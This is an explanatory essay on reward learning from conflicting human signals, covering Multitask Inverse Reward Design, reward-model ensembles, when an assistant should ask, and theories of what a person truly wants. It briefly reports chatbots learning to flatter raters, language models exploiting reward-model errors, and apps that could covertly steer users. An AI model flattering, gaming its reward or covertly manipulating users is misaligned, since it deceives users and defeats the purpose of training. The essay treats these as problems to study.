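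Weighting by certainty could make a systematic conflict worse. Someone who repeats the same biased demonstration produces consistent data, and models trained on consistent data tend to agree with one another. The driver's gap never varies, so this method would probably give her driving a high weight.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Lowering β for demonstrations makes sense when limited skill causes errors in no particular direction, as slippery controls do. If the errors always go the same way, as with a joystick that tips the cup whenever the arm moves, it is better to correct the learner's list of the motions people could have made.

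When effort causes the conflict, fitting β on a task with a known reward may give a misleading value. Volunteers probably try harder in a short test than on an ordinary evening, so the fitted β will be too high for their everyday behaviour, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Measuring β under ordinary conditions, or modelling effort as a penalty, is better. Relying more on comparisons is reasonable if a machine will do the work instead of the person.

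Neither weighting the two signals nor using them in order properly represents an aspirational judgement. A low β models the person's habits as slips when applied to demonstrations, and her ideals as careless answers when applied to comparisons. Either setting may produce a machine she likes, but no calibration test can show which one is right.

When framing causes the conflict, the right fix depends on what the framing changes. If people want one thing as drivers and another as passengers, the learner needs a separate reward for each role. If a short clip hides the consequences of an action, researchers should show a longer clip. Until they do, the learner should trust comparisons less on that point, though not necessarily on others.

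Using demonstrations before comparisons works best when the demonstrations are roughly right but incomplete, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where they gave the agents a starting point. This order is less suitable when the demonstrations consistently point the wrong way and the agent keeps being trained to imitate them, as in Enduro. Phasing out the imitation doesn't solve this in general, because it hurt the Atari agents that still needed the demonstrations.

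### When demonstrations deserve more weight

In many of the cases so far, the demonstrations were the weaker signal, but sometimes a learner should trust them more. The clearest example is when the demonstrator is skilled and the judges can't see what makes the work good. This happened in Private Eye, where comparisons of short clips conveyed little of the tester's skill. Similarly, an experienced nurse may slow down for a reason, but someone watching a short video would mistake this for hesitation.

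Demonstrations also deserve more weight when the person will have to put in time and effort that her comparisons ignore. Suppose an app plans a week of dinners that a woman has to cook herself. Shown two menus, she prefers the one with a slow-cooked stew on Tuesday, but on Tuesdays she gets home at eight and makes an omelette. Her choice of menu shows which dinner she would rather eat, while her cooking shows which one she thinks is worth making at that hour. The app should therefore give more weight to what she cooks, though a robot that cooked for her should probably give more weight to her choice of menu.

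How much weight each signal deserves also depends on the machine's role. A system that assists the driver while she drives should give more weight to how she drives than to choices she made as a passenger, unless her usual gap is unsafe.

Another weakness of comparisons is that a model trained against them can learn to please the judge, as flattering chatbots do. Replies written in advance by good counsellors don't change in response to what a chatbot does. If users favour flattery in their ratings but the counsellors don't flatter in their replies, strongly penalising the chatbot for drifting from those replies is a reasonable safeguard, though it also makes it harder for the chatbot to improve on them.

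## Trusting neither signal fully

Giving each signal its own weight requires engineers to judge which one deserves more trust. Without a good basis for that judgment, they can make the learner less sure of both. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) worked out a way to do this in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices confidently infers that she prefers cake. At least one of these inferences is wrong. Alice may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and choose cake in moments of weakness. Multiplying the evidence from the two sources would hide this conflict, so they want the learner to treat a broad range of rewards as possible.

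### Four flights

In their other example, an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She has said she wants the shortest one, so the assistant infers weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually preferred cheaper flights, which implies −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Averaging the two gives −5 per dollar and −5 per hour.

| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her past choices | Score from the averaged weights |
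|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

An assistant that uses the averaged weights books the $2 flight without hesitation. It assumes an hour is worth exactly a dollar to Alice, although her statements imply $9 and her choices imply 11 cents.

Suppose the assistant instead treats all the weights between the two as equally likely. The $1 flight then has a 12.5% chance of being the best for her, the $2 flight 46%, the $6 flight 22% and the $9 flight 19%. Any of the four could still be best, so the assistant has a reason to ask her.

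The broader belief helps only because the assistant can ask. If it had to book immediately, each flight's expected score would depend only on the average weights, and it would choose the $2 flight anyway. If it asks and Alice answers accurately, it can expect to do 5.6 points better. At the average weights, that improvement is worth a little over a dollar to her, so the assistant should ask unless the question would bother her more than losing that amount.

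### From two rewards to a range of rewards

Blending weights does not account for the behavior the blended reward produces. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights leave from the airport near Alice's home, and the $2 flight leaves from one three hours away. The weights inferred from her words and those inferred from her past choices would each select a flight from the nearby airport, but their average would select the flight from the distant one.

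Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore look for rewards that produce behaviour in between. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats a reward written by a fallible designer as evidence about the true one. To draw one reward from the new distribution, the learner does the following:

1. It picks a random proportion between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a batch of behaviour, in which that proportion of the runs pursues the reward inferred from Alice's words and the rest pursues the one inferred from her choices.
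3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward that best explains the whole batch, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating this many times gives a collection of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the collection to have four properties:

- Where both original rewards lead to the same behaviour, the new ones should too.
- The two original behaviours should be about equally common, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't drown out the other.
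- Each signal may have got a few weights wrong, so the collection should include every reward that takes each weight from one signal or the other.
- It should include all the trade-offs between the two that the signals imply, such as every value of Alice's time from 11 cents to $9 an hour.

Keeping to behaviour both signals agree on makes the learner useful, and allowing for wrong weights makes it cautious, but these aims can conflict. The basic method keeps to this behaviour and balances the two signals, but it doesn't guarantee the other two properties when the signals disagree about more than one feature.

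The basic method handles these flights badly because they differ in both cost and time. An even mixture describes someone who takes the $1 flight half the time and the $9 flight the other half, spending an average of $5 and five hours. If she picked flights at random, she would average only $4.50 and 4.25 hours. The reward that best explains her behaviour is therefore one under which she prefers to pay more and fly longer.

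A variant with independent features also simulates rewards that take the weight on cost from one signal and the weight on hours from the other. For Alice these are (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), which both favour the $2 flight. This makes the intermediate rewards more sensible. For example, an even mixture of $2 and $9 trips is best explained by a reward that favours the $6 flight. But the number of combinations doubles with each disputed feature, and the variant keeps agreed behaviour only if all the combinations lead to it.

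For the basic method, Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in the collection is at least as good for Alice, on average, as following the worse of the two original rewards. This is because each new reward reproduces the average behaviour of its batch, which is a mixture of the two original behaviours. Averaging the weights has no such guarantee, since the distant airport might be worse for her than either extreme. The guarantee is modest, because choosing one signal at random would also satisfy it. It also covers only the situation the learner simulated, not a different set of flights.

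### Making dough and stopping

They tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't reverse any step. In one test, one reward valued only toast and the other only cake. The agent scored each action by a rule that penalises closing off options:

score = expected reward − caution × average loss of options

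The loss of options is how much less reward the agent can still get after the action than if it had done nothing, averaged over the possible rewards. Dough is useful for both toast and cake, so the agent should make it and then stop.

A simplified calculation shows why the agent stops. Suppose the two rewards are equally likely, toast is worth 1 under one and cake is worth 0.7 under the other, each step of delay reduces the reward by 2%, and caution is 1. Making toast has an expected reward of 0.5 but loses an average of 0.34 by giving up the cake, so it scores 0.16. Waiting scores 0.49. If cake were worth only 0.01, toast would score 0.495 and the agent would make it.

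In the experiment, an agent that added the two rewards always made toast. The basic method and its variant were the best at preventing this when the toast reward was much larger than the cake reward. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) had also added two rewards, one inferred from the state of a room and one specified by a designer, and acknowledged that they would conflict.

Another test shows the trade-off between caution and usefulness. One reward function assigned 3 to cake, the other assigned 3 to toast, and both assigned 1 to pasta. With the basic method, the agent made dough, since pasta wasn't the best option under either reward. With the variant, it left the flour alone, because both high values might be mistakes, in which case pasta would be best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count either behaviour as correct, depending on which property they are testing.

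A distribution can also be too broad. When both signals favoured cake, the agent made one under every method except the one that used a bell curve centred between the two weights. That curve left about a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent avoided making it.

### What the kitchen leaves out

Neither signal in these tests came from a person. The researchers wrote most of the rewards by hand and inferred the others from a cake already in the kitchen. They also never tested having the agent ask for clarification, so the results show an agent stopping at a sensible point but not what happens next.

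If nobody answers, the agent waits by the dough indefinitely. In some runs it never reached the dough, because the inferred rewards gave dough a negative value. Outside a simulation, options can disappear while an agent waits, as when a flight sells out. A car can't wait for an answer, because it has to keep some distance from the car in front at every moment. It would have to ask the driver before setting off, or start with a cautious distance that she can easily change.

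The method starts from two finished rewards instead of the data behind them, so, unlike with the dirty pans, the result doesn't depend on how much of each signal the engineers collected. But unless they adjust the mixing proportions, a reward inferred from one careless remark counts as much as one inferred from a thousand bookings.

The method also fails when both signals contain the same error, as they would for the driver who misjudges stopping distances. It is designed to preserve what the signals have in common, so it wouldn't lead the system to ask her about the mistake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn that the method could require too much computation to be practical in realistic settings, because drawing a single reward takes a full round of inverse reinforcement learning.

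Their agent is meant to act, learn and keep its options open at once, as in an assistance game, where a machine helps a person without being able to observe their shared goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored such games only in simple settings, partly because planning under this uncertainty is so hard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also recommends preserving a person's options, including her freedom to change her mind, when estimates of her preferences conflict, but doesn't specify how much caution is enough.

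### Ensembles and pessimism

Researchers who train language models have tried a related approach, in which they train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models rate it differently. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two with different pretraining seeds would rank a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles made it harder for a language model to exploit errors in its reward, but didn't prevent it. When all five reward models gave formulaic answers high scores, the language model learned to write them.

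These reward models all learned from the same comparisons, so their disagreement shows where the comparisons leave the reward unclear, but not where they conflict with demonstrations. An ensemble could include some models trained on each signal, though their scores might not be on the same scale. Even models trained on the same comparisons can give scores that differ by a constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to train theirs to keep scores near zero before they could meaningfully use measures such as the lowest score.

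Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −λ × log(average of exp(−reward / λ))

Here λ is the penalty for drifting from the imitator, and it also sets the degree of caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2, for an average of 1.2. The cautious reward is 1.06 when λ is 10, −0.46 when λ is 1, and −1.84 when λ is 0.1, so it moves from the average towards the lowest score as λ falls. The paper contains no experiments, and the formula helps only if the models disagree where they are likely to be wrong.

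Pessimism of this kind often assumes that the uncertainty comes from having too little data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a simple example in which ordinary training chooses an action whose estimated reward is slightly higher than another's but far less certain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and proves that the loss from choosing a worse answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. That guarantee doesn't cover a systematic conflict, which more observations don't resolve.

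Caution can also make a machine much worse at its job. *UBP2* (2026) penalised simulated robots for choosing plans with uncertain outcomes. The success rate fell from 86% to 51% in one task and from 78% to 31% in another, though these averages are imprecise. The researchers suspect that their measure of uncertainty was good for guiding exploration but poor at identifying risk.

### When a question is worth asking

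A learner doesn't need to resolve every conflict. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant act if one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, and ask only if there is no such action. If a flight cost $1 and took one hour, the assistant could book it without finding out how Alice values her time.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it had enough information to act. The wording of the request caused some of these errors. In a separate test using pairs of similar tasks, where only one task in each pair required the model to intervene, stating the response format more clearly raised the share of pairs it got entirely right from 77% to 98%. These tasks involved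 missing information, not contradictory evidence about one person.

Contradictory evidence seems to be harder. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models stored memories about invented users, with 541 conflicts that the memories couldn't resolve. Some users kept adopting and abandoning a habit, such as an exercise routine. In those cases, language-model graders gave the models an average of about 3.5 out of 4 for sticking to the recorded facts, but less than 0.7 for asking a useful question. Fixed rules, such as trusting the latest record or always asking, didn't solve the problem. A more flexible policy let the model commit, give conditional advice, ask, check a source, wait or suggest a reversible trial, which for Alice might mean ordering toast for a week. This policy helped some models more than others.

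Asking Alice also assumes that her answer will be informative. If she said toast to impress her friends, she may say it again. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns assistants that must decide whether a user's preferences have really changed, proves that asking beats a forced decision when:

cost of asking + chance the answer is wrong < chance of being wrong without asking

Suppose the learner assigns a 60% chance to Alice really wanting toast, so choosing toast without asking would be wrong 40% of the time. If asking is 5% as bad as a mistake and her answers are wrong 25% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 5% + 25% = 30% of a mistake. That is less than 40%, so the learner should ask. If her answers are wrong 40% of the time, the total rises to 45%, and it shouldn't ask. The proof doesn't show how accurate real answers are.

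How the assistant asks also affects what it learns. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by writing instructions, and often didn't recognise which worked better for them. So the assistant should probably show Alice the four flights instead of asking her to describe what she wants. The paper leaves open what happens when people's statements and choices conflict, as Alice's do.

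Alice may also be undecided. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that a forced comparison treats a choice made under inner conflict as if the person fully endorsed it. It considers letting people report conflict or indifference instead. If Alice says she doesn't mind which flight she takes, the assistant can book any of them. If she says she is torn, it should wait or book a ticket she can cancel.

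*Vision* (2026), a paper on home assistants, suggests letting users limit or postpone questions, because too many are a burden. It also considers households whose members want different things. If Alice orders the cake but it is her husband who says they should eat toast, asking only Alice won't settle the matter. The assistant could point out the disagreement, suggest a reversible compromise, or follow a rule they agreed on earlier.

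## Which behaviour or judgement should count as what a person wants

If you ask Alice whether she really wants toast or cake, her answer is another judgement, so someone still has to decide whether her judgements or her behaviour should count as what she wants. Economists and philosophers have defended several answers, mostly without considering machines.

Suppose Nora uses a news app. On the train each morning she saves long articles to read later, and when the app shows her two sample feeds, she says the one that starts with long articles is better than the one that starts with short video clips. But at ten in the evening she scrolls past the articles and watches clips. Her scrolling is the demonstration, and her verdict on the samples is the comparison. She gave both signals herself, and she reads well, so limited skill doesn't explain the conflict. The app has to decide what to show her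 first at ten o'clock.

### Choice as the standard

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it. A shopper who buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money reveals a preference for tea. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists usually go further and assume that revealed preferences are also a person's true interests. Laibson (2010), who co-wrote that paper, calls this assumption a philosophical position.

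The best argument for treating a person's choices as what she wants is that anyone who overrules them has to claim to know better than she does, and such claims are hard to check and easy to abuse.

Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people also act out of commitment, for example to keep a promise, even when they expect to be worse off for it. A guest who takes the smaller of two apples out of politeness hasn't shown that she prefers small apples. We can infer little from her choice without knowing her reason, which isn't part of the observed behaviour. Similarly, Nora may watch a clip only because a friend made it and will ask her about it.

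Another difficulty is that saving an article is a choice too. Beshears and colleagues show with a simple model of present bias how one person can reveal two opposite preferences. Suppose reading an article costs Nora 4 units of effort in the evening and is worth 6 to her the next day, and she gives anything that isn't immediate half its weight. The article's value to her is then:

in the morning: −(1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 6) = 1

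at ten in the evening: −4 + (1/2 × 6) = −1

She saves the article and later skips it. An app that learns only from what she does in the evenings counts the skipping, not the saving, as what she wants, and the theory of revealed preference doesn't justify favouring one over the other.

### Choice minus mistakes

Beshears and colleagues keep choices as evidence but give less weight to those that probably reflect mistakes. They list five warning signs: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, lack of experience, marketing by third parties, and delayed consequences. Retirement saving shows how much a default can matter. According to Laibson, about 40% of new employees at a typical American firm are in the savings plan after a year if they have to sign up, 50% if they only have to tick a box, 70% if the firm makes them choose, and 90% if it enrols everyone who doesn't opt out. These rates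 can't all show how many employees want to save.

At least three of the warning signs apply to Nora's evenings. The next clip plays automatically, the makers of the clips compete for her attention, and most of the benefit of reading an article comes later.

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate what people would want if they didn't make mistakes, and recommend combining them because none is ideal. Researchers can model people's biases explicitly, require an active choice, average over many people, or consult experts. They can also give more weight to experienced people. New credit-card holders, for example, pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees were mistakes. Finally, researchers can ask people what they want. It would be odd to ignore the 70% of American smokers who said they wanted to quit, even though saying so committed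 them to nothing.

These methods give different answers in Nora's case. If she has scrolled every evening for five years, her experience favours the clips, while her own statements favour the articles. Beshears and colleagues advise governments to withdraw when the measures conflict. A government can do this by not giving advice about pensions, but an app has to show something at the top of the screen.

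Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, overrule fewer choices. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They set aside a choice mainly when evidence suggests she misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain, for example, sometimes step into traffic because they look the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. By the same reasoning, the app should ignore a tap on a headline that described an investigation but linked to an advertisement.

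Nora's evening choice passes this test, because she knows what the clips are and that the articles are there. Her morning choice passes too, so neither option counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel describe two ways people try to settle such a conflict. Some trust the earlier choice because choosing in advance protects her from temptation, while others trust the later one because she can't appreciate her tiredness until she feels it. We can't tell from her choices alone who is right. Asking her to choose between the two doesn't help, because that would be another choice made in advance. Counting her choices doesn't help either, because she picks the clips most evenings but would have picked the article at every earlier moment.

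The rule gives no answer in exactly the cases where people disagree, but an engineer can still use it to find which pairs of options need a value judgement. If Nora picks a well-sourced report over a rumour both in the morning and at night, the app can rank those two without deciding whether her morning or night choices should count more.

### What a better-informed self would want

The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. This explains why someone with a nut allergy doesn't really want a dish she ordered without knowing that it contains nuts. His definition doesn't automatically favour serious reading. Nora might give up the clips if she learned that they ruin her sleep, or the articles if she learned that she forgets them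 within a week.

But enough information would make Nora a different person. If she already knew everything in the articles, she would have no reason to read them. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The informed Nora, as an adviser, can recommend articles that she doesn't need to read herself. It remains unclear why the real Nora should defer to this adviser, since someone who vividly understood every life open to her might no longer care about things that Nora loves.

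Careful reflection can also lead to more than one answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who noticed that two of his preferences contradicted his theory of rational choice. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, saw that the same 11 tickets made the difference in both cases, and reversed his second preference. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they find no reason to think this was the only correct resolution. Savage's theory would also have allowed him to reverse the first preference instead.

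### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object more generally to "purifying" preferences by removing mistakes. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it. If those facts don't determine which option is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. So even after all of Joe's mistakes are removed, his choice may still depend on the display.

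According to Infante and colleagues, economists who expect a stable preference to emerge are in effect picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology doesn't support this picture. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by what he pays attention to, and calling one pattern of attention correct and another mistaken doesn't improve the explanation. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but the slow kind probably evolved later to support the fast kind, and it needn't be able to produce consistent preferences on its own.

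They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. It is less clear that Nora's scrolling is a mistake, and her morning judgement may depend on her circumstances just as much as her scrolling does. In a field experiment they describe, workers choosing a free snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Similarly, a rested person on a train may underestimate how hard a long article will be to read at ten at night.

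The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that nobody needs an inner agent to see what Joe prefers. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that he would rather have the fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that regret also depends on context. In front of the mirror Joe regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having too little money to buy it. He values spontaneity as well as sticking to his resolutions. If we ask him which of these reflects his true self, his answer may also depend on where he is.

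*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, which treats rationality as consistency among a person's attitudes rather than as a mental process. Nora's purified preferences are those of a consistent person who is otherwise as similar to her as possible, so no inner agent is needed to produce them. Nora intends to read tonight and believes that she must close the clips to do so, but she doesn't intend to close them. She could become consistent by forming that intention or by dropping her plan to read. If both changes are equally small, the definition doesn't determine which one to use, and the article acknowledges this kind of problem.

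*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies two principles that economists use to decide what a person wants: her wants don't depend on context, and her own choices determine what they are. When her choices do depend on context, economists can't keep both principles. The app must either overrule one of Nora's choices or accept that she wants different things at different times. Thoma (2020) calls the criticism of purification powerful but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can withstand it. Their rule doesn't require hidden preferences, but it also leaves Nora's conflict unresolved.

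Infante and colleagues allow a less ambitious use of consistent models. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. She can fit a consistent model to those answers to reach a decision, without claiming that the model describes something hidden in the patient's mind. Engineers could likewise treat the reward that a fused learner infers for Nora as a simplification that lets the app act, but they would still have to justify the simplification they chose.

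### Wishes about one's own wishes

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants the craving not to move him to act. Frankfurt held that the addict identifies with this second desire, so the craving moves him against his own will. Nora likewise wants the clips but wishes she would act on her interest in the articles instead.

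This supports the articles using only Nora's own attitudes, without an expert or an imaginary adviser. It also distinguishes her from a neighbour who scrolls just as much but doesn't mind. An app that tracks only behaviour would treat them alike.

But a wish about oneself can be copied from others or vain. Nora may want to be someone who reads long articles because her colleagues quote them at lunch, or because she likes to think of herself as serious. Such a wish doesn't seem to deserve more authority than a simple liking for clips. We could ask whether she approves of her own vanity, but then we could ask the same about that approval. Bernheim and Rangel raise the same problem about choices between choices, which have no natural stopping point and where each level may contradict the one below.

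One practical test is whether she would still have the wish if nobody ever found out what she read. This would show whether she wants to impress her colleagues, but not whether she wants to impress herself.

### Protecting opportunity

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, goes further. He would stop asking which preference is real and protect people's opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. In a reply to a symposium on his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he defends putting opportunity before welfare. As a contractarian, he looks for arrangements that people could agree to for their mutual benefit. He addresses citizens themselves, whereas most welfare economists imagine advising a benevolent planner. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want those who act on their behalf to respect those choices.

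For Nora, this would mean keeping both the articles and the clips easy to find and letting her change her mind as often as she likes. The app wouldn't need a theory of how her mind works, and its owners would have less excuse for deciding what is good for her.

However, she already has both options at ten o'clock, and opportunity alone doesn't determine which should come first. Larger menus can also discourage people from choosing. In one set of American pension plans that Beshears and colleagues describe, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds offered. Nora might even want the app to lock the clips after ten. The lock would add an opportunity in the morning and remove one in the evening, so we would still have to decide between what she wants in the morning and what she wants in the evening.

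*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of the alternative Sugden proposes. Thoma thinks Sugden hasn't given enough reason to adopt that alternative, because Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives his criticism.

### Paternalism and manipulation

All of these positions except the first and Sugden's allow someone to act against some of Nora's choices for her own good. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter. If customers tend to take whatever is there, she can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, so she may as well put the fruit first. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism, which Sunstein describes as steering people in certain directions while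 preserving their freedom of choice. The order of a news feed influences people in much the same way.

Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2018) objects in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* that they switch between two interpretations of this phrase. For Nora, the phrase is ambiguous simply because she judges differently in the morning and at night.

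Infante and colleagues also object to describing the steering as help with mistakes. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate openly overrules the child, without claiming that the child is mistaken about enjoying it. But someone who calls Nora's scrolling a mistake can overrule her while claiming only to carry out her wishes.

Hausman and Welch accept much of what Thaler and Sunstein say about welfare, but they worry about control, and they contrast nudges with rational persuasion, which leaves a person in charge of her deliberation. If the app reminds Nora at ten that she saved three articles, it gives her a reason she can accept or ignore. If it secretly makes the clips load slowly, it may get her to read just as much, but it bypasses her judgement. Beshears and colleagues use the example of a doctor, who may advise and even decide for a patient, but only with authority the patient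 has delegated and can take back.

Manipulation is a greater danger when the system keeps learning from the person it influences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences may be adaptive, meaning that people come to want what they are used to getting. After two years of being served almost nothing but clips, Nora might be content with them. If her later approval is the test, the app can pass by changing what she approves of. Judgements she made before the app had much influence on her are better evidence, though they may be out of date.

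### What an AI system should aim at

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers six candidates for what an AI system should be aligned with. Suppose Nora also told the app last month to put her saved articles first. The table shows what the app would do at ten o'clock under each candidate.

| Target | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Show the articles first, even when she is ill in bed |
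| Expressed intentions | Show the articles first, but not when she is ill, since she clearly didn't mean that |
| Revealed preferences | Show the clips first, if only her evenings count |
| Informed preferences | Show whichever she would choose if she knew how each affects her |
| Interests | Do what is good for her, which may be to suggest sleep |
| Values | Support what she or her society considers worthwhile, perhaps being well informed |

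*Position* (2024), a review of alignment research, summarises three of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences: people want some things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel favours values as the target. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues similarly that instructions, intentions and preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Because people also disagree about values, it concludes that they need to agree on principles for AI, which Nora can't do alone.

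*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as hard to put into practice. It defines values more narrowly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Using this definition, the app could ask Nora to recall an article she was glad to have read and what she had hoped to get from it. She might say she wanted to understand the subject well enough to explain it to her son. Some clips would help her do that and many long articles wouldn't, so part of her conflict may have come from using length as a stand-in for what she cared about.

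In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano avoids some of these questions by considering systems that infer less about a person. At one end of his spectrum, an ambitious learner infers a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. At the other end, a narrow learner infers only her more immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano argues that researchers have been too quick to dismiss narrow learning, because people who get reliable help with their immediate goals may be able to form and carry out sophisticated long-term plans themselves.

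A narrow learner could find Nora a good article about housing policy when she asks for one, without a theory of the life she wants to lead. But it can't avoid the conflict entirely, because reading tonight and relaxing tonight are both narrow goals of hers. The ambitious approach faces the objections to idealised preferences. Christiano suggests that an outcome might be valuable to the extent that a person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. Savage's case suggests that the conclusion of that deliberation could depend on where it starts.

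In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basis for AI alignment. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values, that rational people need not behave as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

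On this view, the question about Nora becomes what a good news app owes its readers. A good personal assistant would mention the saved articles once and then drop it, while a good librarian would find what she asked for without tracking whether she read it. Such standards can rule out deception whatever Nora prefers. But someone has to assign the role, and a company that calls its app entertainment can use that label to justify leading with clips. The negotiation could correct that only if readers had real influence over it. Even a good assistant has to work out what Nora wants before helping her, so a role limits how the app may treat her wishes but doesn't settle which of them counts.

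More recent work on AI hasn't settled on one of these positions either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends preserving a person's freedom to change her mind, which is close to Sugden's view. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) is closer to Bernheim and Rangel's, because it would let people report a conflict instead of forcing an answer. Neither paper determines what Nora's screen should show first.

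### Where the verdicts agree

The theories differ less than their number suggests. Almost everyone would discount a tap on a misleading headline as evidence of what Nora wants, except perhaps someone who takes every choice at face value. None of the theories justifies treating her scrolling as the only evidence, because saving an article is also behaviour. Most give the app a reason to keep both kinds of content available. They differ on whether the app may steer her secretly, which someone concerned only with her welfare could accept if it worked, and on what should come first on an evening when she has said nothing.

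On such evenings the app could show Nora one saved article beside one clip and let her pick. Her pick would count as another choice for Bernheim and Rangel, and as an active decision with no default for Beshears and colleagues. Nora could act on the wish she identifies with and still keep both of the opportunities Sugden values. Being asked every night would be a small nuisance, and seeing the two options together might change her answer, as it did for Hsee's shoppers.

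If she picked the clip thirty evenings in a row, someone who takes choice as the standard would stop offering the article. Frankfurt would ask whether she was annoyed with herself for picking it. Sugden would keep the article one tap away and draw no conclusion about what she really wants.
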